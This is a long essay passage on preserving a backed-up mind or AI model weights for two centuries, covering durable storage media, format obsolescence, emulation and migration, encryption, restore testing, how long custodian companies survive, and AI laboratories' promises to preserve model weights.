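No one can buy a Silica writer or reader. The research ran from 2017 to 2025 and ended without a product. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), a talk to the Library of Congress by the project's research director, describes a path to commercialization "gated only by the laser". Such lasers start at around $50,000.

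### What a heating test can show

Since nobody can wait 10,000 years, the team heated written glass and measured how fast the marks faded. The method relies on the Arrhenius law, which describes how heat speeds up many kinds of decay. *High-capacity optical long data memory based on enhanced Young's modulus* (2018), a paper on a different optical medium, gives it in this form:

L = A × exp(E / kT)

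Here L is the lifetime, T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, E is the energy needed to set off the decay, k is Boltzmann's constant and A is a constant for the material. If the law holds, a plot of the logarithm of L against 1/T is a straight line. The experimenter measures the lifetime at several high temperatures, draws the line and extends it to lower temperatures.

An invented example shows how much the estimated lifetime depends on extrapolation. Suppose the marks last 10 days at 500 °C and 100 days at 440 °C. Extending the line through those two points gives about 740 years at 290 °C and roughly 8 × 10^17 years at room temperature. The room-temperature figure is many times the age of the universe, so we can conclude only that something else will destroy the plate first. If the marks had lasted 80 days at 440 °C instead of 100, the estimate for 290 °C would drop from 740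 years to about 280.

Microsoft measured the marks' decay at 440 to 500 °C, and extrapolating from those measurements gives a lifetime of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C. The team infers that the marks would last even longer at room temperature, but that holds only if the same kind of decay limits their lifetime in a cool vault. The tests left out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, so a custodian can't use them to predict what happens to a plate that is dropped or sits in floodwater.

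In the worked case, this hardly matters for the fading of the marks, because the backup has to last 200 years and the estimated lifetime could be fifty times too long and still be enough. A custodian of glass has more reason to worry about the causes of loss that the estimate omits, and about whether a device that can read the glass will exist.

### DNA

DNA is the most compact medium anyone has proposed. Its chemical units come in four kinds, so each can stand for two bits. A laboratory writes data by synthesising short strands and reads it by sequencing them. *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems* (El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis, 2026) assumes that the DNA would last 1,000 years and cites a density of 455 exabytes per gram. At that density, the backup in the worked example would weigh about two millionths of a gram.

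Writing the petabyte would also cost about $20 trillion, at an estimated $19,588 per megabyte in 2025. Reading costs only 22 cents per megabyte, but auditing the whole petabyte would still cost $220 million each time.

El-Shaikh and colleagues compared the total cost of keeping one terabyte for a century in DNA and in Amazon's cheapest archive service. DNA would have to become 100 million to a billion times cheaper to compete. The cost of writing it has fallen by about 15% a year, but they expect tape to keep getting cheaper too, by 10% a year, so on present trends the two costs would not meet until 2332. Packing twice as much data into each strand would only halve the cost. If a breakthrough in synthesis made prices fall by 80% a year, writing to DNA would be as cheap as writing to tape by 2060. They present these dates as scenarios, and extending a trend for three centuries is too uncertain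 to support a firmer prediction.

A client placing a backup today can leave DNA out.

### Film, and a mine in the Arctic

Film is less compact, but people already use it. The Norwegian company Piql prints data onto film as patterns that a camera can read. Each reel holds 120 gigabytes and should last between 500 and 1,000 years, according to Interia's *300 metrów pod arktyczną zmarzliną zakopują "pamięć świata". Dołącza nowy kraj*. In 2017 Piql opened a vault for these reels, the Arctic World Archive, about 300 metres down in a former coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. The vault has no electricity or network connection and relies on the permafrost to keep it cold.

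An independent foundation has run the archive since 2025, La Opinión's *El Ártico guarda la memoria digital de la humanidad* (2026) reports. Its ties to Piql remain close, because the company's founder and chief executive, Rune Bjerkestrand, also co-founded the archive with Katrine Loen. They obtained the space by approaching the manager of the local mining company, according to their interview in Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026).

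The archive has taken more than 130 deposits from 35 countries. No committee decides what is worth keeping, so the collection is varied. It includes manuscripts from the Vatican Library, records from Brazil and Norway, a scan of Munch's *The Scream*, and Chopin's handwritten scores. In February 2026 the archive received its first African deposit, papers on the history and customs of the Umuchieze community in Nigeria. The depositors were guarding against a custodian at home that had already lost records. Chima Korieh, a historian of West Africa, told Interia that most of the state papers that should be in Nigeria's archives have vanished since independence in 1960.

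The best-known deposit is the GitHub Arctic Code Vault. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took a snapshot of its public projects on 2 February 2020 and stored it on film as QR codes. The snapshot contains a large part of the world's open-source software. A mind that depends on software written later would need its own deposit.

The weak point is getting a reel back out. Rosenthal, who spent the summer of 1969 on a geological survey in Svalbard, concludes that survivors of even a mild apocalypse wouldn't manage to reach the mine. Without flights, they would have to get to Tromsø in northern Norway and then cross 591 miles of very stormy sea. For a mind's backup, an ordinary bankruptcy is a more likely emergency, and flights would still be running. But a war or a change of government could also make a single island vault unreachable. A second set could therefore be kept somewhere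 easier to visit, since the same film would last about 1,000 years at room temperature, according to a reader's comment under Rosenthal's talk.

Other durable media are further from use. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) lists several in development, including Cerabyte, DOTS and SPhotonix, whose developers promise lifetimes of hundreds to thousands of years. Tadic runs a digital preservation company and strongly wants such a medium, but the only large-scale storage media she counts as available in March 2026 are disk, flash and tape, all at least 23 years old.

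### Rosenthal's case against long-life media

Rosenthal regards the idea that near-permanent media will solve archiving as "seductive but impractical". Most of his reasons concern the market.

Archives buy very little storage. According to Rosenthal's *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), manufacturers shipped only 4% as much capacity on LTO tape as on hard disks in 2021, for 1.8% of the revenue. Any new archival medium must compete for a share of that small revenue. A planned one-terabyte optical disc for archives failed in 2023 because too few customers wanted it. Silica's laser would become cheap only if it sold in large numbers, and archives alone won't buy enough. Rosenthal calls the project excellent research and thinks it has the best chance of any rival to tape, but he predicts it will fail commercially.

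Most of an archive's cost is machines, space and staff, so a cheap medium does not make the whole archive cheap. An IBM tape robot, for example, costs about $20,000, while the cartridges to fill it cost about $4,000. A custodian who buys an expensive glass writer pays now for savings that arrive over decades, which is hard to justify when the money could earn interest instead.

The machines that read the media may also disappear. Rosenthal has DVDs that he wrote nearly 18 years ago, on cheap discs with no special care, and they are still perfectly readable. But streaming has destroyed most of the demand for optical discs and drives, so the discs may well outlast the last working player. The risk is greater for a plate that only one company's machine can read. Tadic therefore wants any new medium to have more than one maker and customers to be able to own the reading equipment.

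Durable media protect only against decay, so the custodian needs several copies anyway. A custodian who checks those copies can use unreliable disks. Backblaze's chief technology officer calculated that halving the failure rate of its disks was worth paying only about 0.1% more for them.

Much of this matters less for a mind than for a library. Rosenthal is writing about data that "can no longer earn its keep", held by institutions reluctant to spend money on it. A client with one petabyte and a person's life at stake might pay ten times the price of tape. Money doesn't help, though, if no one makes the product or if the devices that can read it disappear. Rosenthal's time horizon is also shorter, since he considers a digital archive designed to last a century very ambitious.

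### What happens when the upkeep stops

The first argument for sealed media is that they can survive if a custodian stops looking after them. Rosenthal accepts that glass "survives benign neglect", and Black argues that a glass archive costs very little except when someone writes or reads a plate.

Disks can survive some neglect as well. Suppose the custodian keeps seven replicas on 23 disks each, then stops all upkeep, and the disks go on failing at the 1.36% a year that Backblaze reported for 2025. One replica alone has only a 21% chance of having all its disks working after five years. With seven, a piece of the backup is gone only if all seven disks that hold it have failed. Counting failed disks alone, and assuming that they fail independently, the chance of losing some part of the backup is

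- 0.1% after 20 years,
- 16% after 50 years,
- 96% after 100 years.

The real risk is probably higher, because old disks fail more often. But Rosenthal recently found a bag of seven miniature hard disks, some of them about 26 years old, and five still worked. That is close to what you would expect from a steady failure rate of 1.36% a year, though seven disks are too few to show much.

Several sets of disks might survive a ten-year lapse in maintenance if nobody sells or wipes them, but not a century-long one. Glass or film should be almost unaffected by either. A custodian could easily face a long lapse over 200 years, which is the best reason to keep a sealed copy.

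Sealed media also help protect earlier versions of a mind that edits itself. The devices that read silica cannot write to it, and those that write to it cannot return finished voxels to their original state, so neither malware nor a later version of the mind could quietly alter the earlier one, though someone could still smash the plates.

The main objection to sealed media comes from archivists. They are used to checking their files on a schedule, but vendors ask them to trust the plate instead. As Tadic puts it, "Digital preservation can't be 'store and ignore'". A sealed plate also preserves any error made when it was written, so the custodian should read back the whole backup before sealing it. One glass reader would need about 257 days to read a petabyte at 45 megabytes a second, the speed Black considers sufficient, and eight would need about a month. After that, reading a few plates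 every decade would test both the glass and the reader. The custodian should also spread error-correcting data across the plates, so that the backup can still be restored if one or two are lost.

### One petabyte for 200 years

The table compares the media for a single replica of the worked backup. The number of moves comes from a formula by El-Shaikh and colleagues, which subtracts one from the number of years, divides the result by the life of the medium and rounds down.

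| Medium | Units per petabyte | Replaced every | Moves in 200 years | Units used in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, 44 TB | 23 | 5 years | 39 | 920 |
| Tape, 40 TB | 25 | 7 years | 28 | 725 |
| Tape, 40 TB, kept for its full rated life | 25 | 30 years | 6 | 175 |
| Fused-silica plate, 4.84 TB | 207 | not replaced | 0 | 207 |
| Borosilicate plate, 2.02 TB | 496 | not replaced | 0 | 496 |
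| Film reel, 120 GB | 8,334 | not replaced | 0 | 8,334 |

At Backblaze's failure rate, about 63 disks would also fail early and need replacing. The totals for disk and tape assume that capacities never grow, which is too pessimistic. If 100-terabyte disks arrive, each later generation will need ten disks instead of 23. But bigger disks don't reduce the number of moves, so a custodian with disks would still have to find the money, equipment and competent staff 39 times in a row. The 207 glass plates would make a stack 41 centimetres high, and after writing and checking them, the custodian would have little to do except keep them safe and remember what they are.

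If glass plates were on sale, it would be sensible to keep most replicas on maintained disks or tape and one or two on glass, in different places. Custodians could audit and read the maintained replicas at short notice, and the glass would preserve the data through a long lapse in maintenance. Until glass plates are on sale, the nearest substitute for a petabyte is a set of tapes in a cool, dry store, with at least two drives that can read them. HPE's rating suggests the tapes could remain readable through twenty or thirty years without maintenance, if the drives still work.

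Film is a better option for smaller backups. A two-terabyte file of a trillion AI weights would fit on 17 reels, which a client can order now.

The custodian should store the means of reading any sealed medium in the same place as the medium itself. The Arctic World Archive keeps decoding instructions alongside its reels, and plans to give depositors tokens that record the vault's location for later generations. The equivalent for glass would be a working reader, along with plans for building another and a full description of the decoding program, both printed on film or paper that a person can read with a magnifying glass.

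## Keeping the backup runnable when hardware and software change

To restore a mind from its backup, a custodian needs every bit intact, a machine that can read the bits, and software that can turn them back into a mind. When the bits survive but no current program can interpret them, archivists call the problem format obsolescence.

### The BBC Domesday discs

In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by publishing a new survey on two videodiscs. Pupils at more than 9,000 schools wrote about their areas for the Community Disc, according to Domesday86, a project to recreate the system on modern equipment. The second, the National Disc, held statistics, photographs and news. Both discs needed a special Philips player connected to one of two models of school computer. The University of Michigan School of Information noted that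 those computers were obsolete by the early 2000s.

*Domesday Redux*, an article in Ariadne by three of the rescuers, describes how the material on the Domesday discs was recovered. The discs were still readable, but the surviving players were fragile, and the rescuers had no documentation for the data structures that held the text. The pictures were stored as single frames of analogue television.

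One team, from the CAMiLEON project at the universities of Leeds and Michigan, copied the data to a modern computer and wrote a program that imitated the old computer and its player. The original Domesday software then ran unchanged.

Adrian Pearce, a programmer, wrote new software instead. He found a complete working system in storage at Brighton and copied its files to a PC through a cable. Some files took over 50 hours, and the strain destroyed the old computer's main circuit board, which he managed to replace. He then worked out the data structures from patterns in the raw bytes and his knowledge of how the original behaved. Better pictures came from the master videotapes, which the BBC still had machines to play. The earliest tapes turned up in the loft of the project's former head. The new version took sixteen months.

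Neither rescue lasted. Paul Wheatley, who worked on CAMiLEON, recalls in *BBC Domesday Reloaded needs emulation to finish the job* (Open Planets Foundation) that the emulator was a "slightly clunky prototype" and that the team could not get the money to make it usable by the public. Pearce's version went online in 2004 and went offline in 2008 after he died suddenly. The BBC put the Community Disc back online in 2011, but not the National Disc. That site closed in 2018, although the National Archives kept a copy. Domesday86 has since recorded the raw signal from several sets of discs and stored it at the Internet Archive, so future rescuers won't need a working player.

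All of these efforts depended on people who remembered the original or on machines that still ran, and a custodian two hundred years from now will have neither.

### Rothenberg's warning and Rosenthal's reply

Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned of this kind of loss in a 1995 article. In the expanded version, *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999), he imagines that in 2045 his grandchildren find a CD in his attic containing a document that would lead them to his fortune. Even if they find a drive, they also need the program that wrote the document, the operating system under that program, and the hardware under both.

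The usual remedy was migration, converting old data or software to work on current systems. Rothenberg thought this was a false promise because each conversion can lose something, and if the archive throws away the original, nobody can find out what was lost. New kinds of software also don't always support what the old ones did. Owners of early hierarchical databases, for example, had to completely redesign many of them to fit the later relational model. He preferred emulation, in which a current machine imitates an old one so that the old software runs unchanged. The archive would keep the original file, its software and a specification of the hardware, and later programmers would write the emulator.

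David Rosenthal, the critic of long-life media, thinks Rothenberg was describing a world that was already ending. Before the web, a single company's program usually defined a format, and the company could change it at will, but many independent programs have to read a web format. Reich and Rosenthal (2025) explain in *Cliff Lynch's festschrift* that a change that made old pages unreadable would split the network, so such a change is nearly impossible to make. Slides from a Rosenthal talk at the Library of Congress (2009) describe an older counterexample, a file system that was 16 years old when Rothenberg wrote and had never had an incompatible change.

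Rosenthal (2010), in *The Half-Life of Digital Formats*, also reports asking the audience at a preservation conference whether any of them had been forced to migrate a widely used format to keep it legible, and no one had. He asked colleagues for a widely used format created after 1995 that had since become obsolete, and Jackson (2010), in *Is obsolescence overrated?*, confirmed that nobody had come up with one. Rosenthal therefore advised archives to keep the original bits and put off conversion, because the money could do more good elsewhere in the meantime, the format might never become obsolete, and if it did, the tools would be better by then.

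Ten years later a widely used format did die. Adobe ended support for Flash, which had carried much of the web's animation and many of its games, at the end of 2020. Rosenthal (2020), in *I Rest My Case*, treats this as proof that he was right about migration, since there was nothing suitable to convert Flash into until 2016, and emulation brought it back. That seems fair, but Flash is also the example of a dead format that people had failed to find in 2010. Emulation didn't restore everything, either. When Internet Archive (2020) began offering Flash works through the emulator Ruffle, it put Ruffle's compatibility at "less than 100%".

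The record supports Rosenthal on ordinary documents in common formats. Rothenberg was right about files that behave like programs, and right that emulation would be the way to save them. But thirty years is a short record compared with a 200-year target, and much of the evidence comes from one side of the argument.

A mind's backup has little of what protects a web page. It is a program, perhaps in a format that hardly anyone else uses. It may also depend on one company's chips, and Rosenthal and colleagues rank proprietary formats tied to proprietary hardware as the hardest to migrate. Backups would be much more likely to stay runnable if millions of minds ran on the same software, because many people would then have a reason to keep old ones working. A client who has a choice should prefer software that many others depend on and whose source code is public.

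### What to store with the mind

Rothenberg wrote that a document file merely describes a document, which comes into existence only when a program runs the file. That is literally true of a mind, though slightly strained for a text file. Campana, Chakaberia and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of data from large physics experiments in *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP*. They hold that nobody can separate the data from the whole environment that processes it, and that people can collect the necessary information effectively only while the data is in active use. For a mind, custodians would need to collect that information before the pause.

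| What to store | What it includes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or neural state | Connection strengths and, for a brain emulation, the current value of every variable in the model | There is nothing to restore |
| Architecture | How the parts connect and what each one calculates | The numbers have no meaning |
| Runtime code | Source code, compilers, libraries, drivers, operating system | Nobody can run the mind without rewriting its software |
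| Numerical behaviour | Number formats, rounding, order of operations, random-number generator | The mind runs, but perhaps not as it did before |
| Memories | Notes, databases and saved context held outside the weights | An AI system loses whatever it learned after training |
| Interfaces | A simulated body and senses for an emulation; tools and message formats for an AI system | The mind wakes cut off, or receives signals it can't interpret |

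The custodian also needs a plain description of how to read all this, because the same bits can mean different things in different formats. The sixteen bits 0011111110000000 stand for 1 in bfloat16, a common format for AI weights, but for 1.875 in the standard half-precision format. A label inside the file would itself be made of bits that someone has to know how to read. Rothenberg proposes an explanation that people can read without special software, which here could be on the film or paper stored with the sealed copy.

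An emulated brain needs signals from eyes, skin and lungs, at the right strength and with the right timing. The interfaces that supply these signals are easy to forget because they seem to belong to the world and not to the mind. Running even a perfect brain file without its simulated body could produce a person in serious distress.

### How the order of addition changes the answer

Numerical behaviour is the least familiar item in the table. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

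- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real machines do the same thing with more digits. In ordinary 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers at every step. A fast chip splits each list into pieces, sums the pieces at the same time and combines the results. Another chip may split the list differently. The same weights and program can therefore give slightly different answers on new hardware, even when both chips work correctly.

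In a language model, the difference usually has no visible effect. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a tiny error changes the choice only when two candidates are almost equally likely. But once one word changes, everything the model writes after it may be different.

An emulated brain would probably be more sensitive, because a tiny difference can decide whether a neuron reaches its firing threshold and sends a pulse. Suppose that small differences double every tenth of a second of simulated time, which is only a guess for illustration. In 32-bit arithmetic, a rounding error of one part in 2^24 would grow as large as the value itself in 2.4 seconds. In 64-bit arithmetic, where the error is one part in 2^53, this would still take only 5.3 seconds.

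It isn't obvious that this would harm anyone. Real brains are noisy, and two identical copies of a person would drift apart within moments if only one of them heard a door slam. Few people would say that hearing the slam had damaged that copy. If the restored mind has the same character, abilities and memories, requiring it to think exactly what it would otherwise have thought next seems too strict.

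A consistent error is more worrying than a random one. If learning strengthens a connection of strength 1 by 0.00000001 at a time, its strength should be 1.1 after ten million steps. In 32-bit arithmetic it stays at exactly 1, because each step is lost to rounding. A mind restored at lower precision could seem normal at first but be unable to learn anything that takes many small changes.

Nobody knows how much deviation a mind could tolerate, so the cautious course is to make exact repetition possible. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of each addition and multiplication. If the custodian also records the order of operations and the exact method for computing functions such as exponentials, any machine that follows the record will produce the same bits. It will run more slowly because it can't reorder the operations for speed, but a future engineer could use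 the exact version to check a faster one.

### Migration

To migrate a mind, engineers convert the stored files to a current format, rewrite the runtime code for current machines, and compare the new version with the old. Migration typically fails when a conversion causes a small loss that nobody notices, and the next conversion starts from the damaged version. If a custodian converts the backup every ten years for 200 years, and each conversion has a 1% chance of doing unnoticed harm, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

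In 2005 the LOCKSS developers demonstrated a system that avoids this build-up of errors. It keeps the original file and converts it only when a reader asks for it, so every conversion starts from the original. In the example, that would bring the risk back down to 1%, provided someone can still interpret a 200-year-old original. A custodian can hedge by keeping the original and every later version.

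Migration used to need a great deal of skilled labour, but AI is reducing the amount required. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has described porting it with AI systems in 2026. Work of that kind suggests that a custodian a century from now won't need someone like Adrian Pearce to spend sixteen months on a migration.

Translating live software is easier than restoring a mind. Programmers can run the old and new versions side by side, they know what the program should do, and users complain when it does something else. The custodian of a paused mind may have no running original and no list of correct outputs to check against. Even if the translation passed every available test, it could still be wrong in ways nobody had thought to test. A translator, human or AI, also can't recover information that nobody stored. If the backup leaves out the rule by which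 synapses change, an AI system may write a plausible one, and the restored mind could seem like the original but be a different person.

### Emulation

With emulation, the custodian saves the mind's complete software environment and a specification of the hardware. Future engineers write a program that behaves like that hardware and load the environment into it. The main advantage is that nobody has to understand the old software in detail.

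The specification must exist, as Rothenberg reasoned, because nobody could have built the machine without it. But the manufacturer may keep it secret or lose it. A client should get the relevant documents while the manufacturer is still selling the chips, or choose hardware whose design is public.

Emulators are often incomplete, and they too can be abandoned. In December 2025 the arts organisation Rhizome announced that it was winding down Conifer, a web-archiving system that The NEXT, a collection of electronic art and literature, had been using for its more complex Flash works. The NEXT's *The Irony of Preservation* (2026) reports that staff retested 282 works in the Flash emulator Ruffle and found that 85 ran. The rest worked only partly, needed more testing or did not work at all.

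Two months later The NEXT announced that it had converted all 680 of its Flash works. To get through the list, staff had paused full functional testing. They added Ruffle to each page, using AI tools to insert the code in longer works, and checked whether anything appeared. That is a sensible compromise for a small team with hundreds of artworks, but if a custodian called a mind "converted" after a similar check, we would know very little about whether it worked properly.

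Emulation is also slow, because the new machine needs several steps to imitate each step of the old one. This matters less for a mind than for a game. A person running at a hundredth of normal speed would find conversation with outsiders difficult, but her own thoughts would seem to pass at the usual rate.

### A small machine for future readers

Around 2000 Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a way to do most of the difficult work in advance. His Universal Virtual Computer is a machine that exists only as a description, kept simple so that a programmer in any century could imitate it. The method has four steps:

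1. While the original system still works, an archivist writes a program for the virtual machine that decodes the stored file. To preserve software, she writes one that imitates the original computer.
2. She stores this program with the file and the description of the virtual machine.
3. In the future, a programmer reads the description and writes an emulator of the virtual machine for whatever computers exist by then.
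4. The old program runs on that emulator and decodes the file.

IBM and the Dutch national library tried the idea on image files. Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay took simplicity further in *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*. They described a virtual machine in about a page and wanted people to be able to build it in an afternoon. Their example was Smalltalk-72, a programming system from the 1970s.

Running today's AI models on a simple emulator is plausible. The core calculation of a language model fits into fewer than a thousand lines of ordinary code, and most of the surrounding software is there to make it fast. The difficulty is speed. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for each word needs about two trillion operations per word, so an emulator running 100 million operations a second would take over five hours to produce one word. A computer a million times faster could produce fifty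 words a second.

The typical failure is a gap in the description. If it omits a single convention, such as which end of a number comes first, the whole system could stop or run wrongly. The archivist's program may also contain mistakes, because writing it is a migration. But she can test it against the original while both are running, which no later engineer will be able to do. She can also give the one-page description to programmers who have never seen the machine and check whether their versions agree.

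The three methods fail in different ways, and the files they need are small compared with a petabyte of data, so a custodian can prepare for all of them. This means keeping the original environment for emulation, the source code for migration, and a slow, exact version that runs on a small virtual machine. The custodian can then check the emulated and migrated versions against the slow one.

### Keys, ciphers and checksums

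If the custodian loses the key to an encrypted backup, nobody can recover the key by guessing. A modern 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Someone who tried a billion billion keys a second for 200 years would test about one in 10^49 of them.

Extra copies of the key protect against loss but, like extra replicas, give thieves more targets. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, eases this tradeoff. A computer turns the key into, for example, five shares. Any three are enough to recover the key, but two reveal nothing about it. If each share independently has a 90% chance of surviving, the key has a 99.1% chance. That is much better than a single copy, but below the 99.75% required for each condition in the worked case. To do better, the holders have to check their shares regularly and replace missing ones while at least three are left.

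Ciphers also weaken. The United States adopted a cipher called DES as a federal standard in 1977, and by 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. DES keys had only 56 bits, so today's ciphers are unlikely to fall in the same way, but nobody can guarantee that they will stay secure for 200 years. The custodian can re-encrypt its own copies when a cipher starts to look weak, but this doesn't protect a copy that a thief took decades earlier and kept until he could decrypt it.

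Because a lost key threatens the mind's existence and an ageing cipher threatens its privacy and safety, a client who fears extinction more than theft may reasonably keep one unencrypted replica in a well-guarded vault. If replicas are encrypted, the decryption program must also run in 200 years, so its description belongs with the other instructions.

Checksums also need replacing before their algorithm is broken. The custodian should verify the file with the old algorithm, compute a new checksum with a stronger one, and have outside witnesses record both checksums with the date. If the custodian waits until the old algorithm is broken, the file may already be a forgery, and the new checksum can show only that it hasn't changed since the replacement.

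### Testing a restore without waking anyone

Computer administrators say that a backup nobody has restored isn't really a backup. They can easily test a backup of a company's accounts by restoring it on a spare machine, checking the result and deleting it. Doing that to a mind might mean waking a person, perhaps in a damaged state, and then ending that copy's life. Even if the restore went well, the custodian would have created a second individual without asking the first. If the mind is an AI system, it may be unclear whether there is anyone to wrong.

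Partial tests avoid most of this, and each leaves something out:

- **Decrypt and load.** Staff decrypt the backup, check its digest and load it into memory without running it. This catches lost keys, missing files and wrong formats. It can't show that the mind would think normally.
- **Run a stand-in.** They run a different network through the same software, with the same architecture but random or harmless contents. This tests the code and the hardware at full scale, but it can't reveal that the real backup lacks something.
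- **Replay parts.** Before the pause, engineers record what goes into and comes out of many small pieces of the mind, such as one layer of a network or a few thousand neurons. Later staff feed the same inputs to the same pieces and compare the results. This uses the real data, but it misses faults in how the pieces work together, and slow failures such as the lost learning described above.
- **Run the whole mind very briefly.** A few milliseconds would test the connections between the parts. Probably nobody can have much of an experience in that time, but no one can say exactly where the safe limit lies, and it might be different for a mind that runs fast.

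Campana and colleagues recommend regular campaigns in which scientists from outside an experiment try to reproduce selected analyses. A custodian should also have outsiders run the test regularly, using only the stored instructions, because staff who have looked after a system for years tend to fill in missing steps from memory without noticing.

Only a full restore tests everything, and a mind facing a long pause could agree to one beforehand. It might ask to be woken for a day every 25 years, by people who can tell it where it is and why. It would also have to decide whether the custodian should then go back to the old backup, in which case it would lose its memories of the day, or save the new state as a new original, which would need its own digests, replicas and recorded tests. On this schedule, no restore would have to bridge more than 25 years of changes in technology, and if one failed,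 some of the people and machines from the last successful restore might still be around.

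## How long firms, foundations and other private bodies last

A mind that asks to be woken every 25 years for two centuries needs someone there to wake it eight times. In the worked case, the custodian must have a 99.75% chance of lasting 200 years, the same probability required for each of the other three conditions. That corresponds to a half-life of about 55,000 years, roughly ten times as long as writing has existed.

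The likeliest custodian today is a company, and there are good statistics on how long companies last.

### The half-life of a listed company

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It counts a company as born in the year it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them.

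Daepp and colleagues found that companies had a slightly lower death rate in the first few years after listing, and that the rate hardly changed with age after that. Industry made little difference either. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how age affects a company's survival. Some thought young firms were most at risk because they lack experience and contacts. Others thought that start-up capital protects firms at first, or that old firms become rigid and fail to adapt.

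The main statistical difficulty was that thousands of the companies were still operating when the data ended in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out would make companies look much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose we watch ten companies for ten years. Five disappear, after 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years, and five are still operating at the end. If we drop the survivors, we count five disappearances in 25 company-years, a hazard of 20% a year. If we include the survivors' 50 years, we count five in 75 company-years, or 6.7% a year. The estimated half-life rises from 3.5 years to about ten.

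One of the paper's methods divides deaths by all the years lived, as in this example, and it gave a half-life of 11.9 years. Another, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, doesn't assume a constant hazard. For each age, it calculates what fraction of the companies known to have reached that age survived the next year, and then it multiplies these fractions together. A company still alive in 2009 counts in every fraction up to its last known age and then drops out. This method gave 10.5 years, and a closely related one gave 10.8. The estimate without the survivors was 7.0 years. The researchers settled on a typical half-life of about ten years.

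With a half-life of ten years, about 3% of companies last 50 years, 0.1% last 100 and one in a million lasts 200.

The 200-year figure is very unreliable. It depends heavily on the half-life: raising that from 7.0 to 11.9 years makes survival for 200 years more than 3,000 times as likely. It also extrapolates from 60 years of data to more than three times that period. Even within the 60 years, a constant hazard seems to underestimate survival at the oldest ages. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their Kaplan–Meier results has about 10% of companies still alive after 50 years, three times the simple estimate. Some of that difference may come from the database, which recorded suspiciously few company deaths before 1975, but the researchers take it as a hint that very long-lived companies are more common than a constant hazard implies.

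### When a death is a merger

A company in this study can "die" while its offices, staff and disks carry on as before. This is how the deaths divide by cause:

| Cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken into private ownership | 2.8% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout or new format | 1.2% |

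Only 8% of the deaths were bankruptcies or liquidations. A half-life of ten years means a total hazard of 6.9% a year, so the hazard from those two causes is about 0.55% a year. If nothing else could end a company's custody, custody would have a half-life of 125 years and a 33% chance of lasting 200 years. But nobody knows what happened to the 28% of companies under "other". If they all closed down, the half-life falls to 28 years and the chance to 0.7%. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore far too pessimistic about custody, but the realistic range of 0.7% to 33% is still far below the 99.75% a client wants.

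A merger is less risky for a backup than a liquidation, in which the liquidator may sell stored data with the firm's other assets, but the risk accumulates over repeated mergers. At the rate in the study, a custodian and its successors would go through about six mergers in 200 years. If each new owner has a 90% chance of keeping the backup, the backup has about a 54% chance of surviving all of them. To meet the target, each new owner would need a 99.96% chance of keeping it, even if there were no other risks.

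A company's new owner usually inherits its contracts but may not share the old owner's reasons for signing them. Someone who bought a firm for its customers could easily see storing a paused mind as just an expense.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where AI developers publish and download model weights. It is the largest change of custody for AI models so far. Nvidia put the price at $12.93 billion and counted more than 3 million models on the site. Hugging Face was ten years old (Fortune, *It's official*, 2026). Ten years is also the half-life of a listed company, though Hugging Face was never listed.

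A year earlier, a client would have had good reason to expect Hugging Face to stay independent. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia and called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia says he then approached it himself. I don't think this has to mean he acted in bad faith.

 

Owners change their minds for ordinary reasons, and a client can't do much about it afterwards.

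Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should close in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every model builder and every make of chip, but its announcement contains no promise about how long the site will keep any particular model.

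A sale can also drive away partners that a custodian relies on. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that rival chip designers may become less willing to use Hugging Face under Nvidia. It compares this to Cursor, a coding tool due to lose access to OpenAI's models because SpaceX bought the company behind it. The custodian of a mind's backup could likewise lose a chip maker or software supplier that stops working with its new owner.

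### What the AI laboratories have promised

Anthropic's promise to keep weights "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" is the clearest that any AI company has made. It covers every model released to the public and, since November 2025, every model used heavily inside the company. Before retiring a model, staff interview it and record its preferences, but they don't commit to acting on them. Anthropic goes a little further in the document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, where it says it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

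Anthropic has done more than this for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had asked in its interview for somewhere to publish its reflections. The continued access matters more to a custodian than the newsletter, because daily use shows that the model can still run. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for other models, since the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

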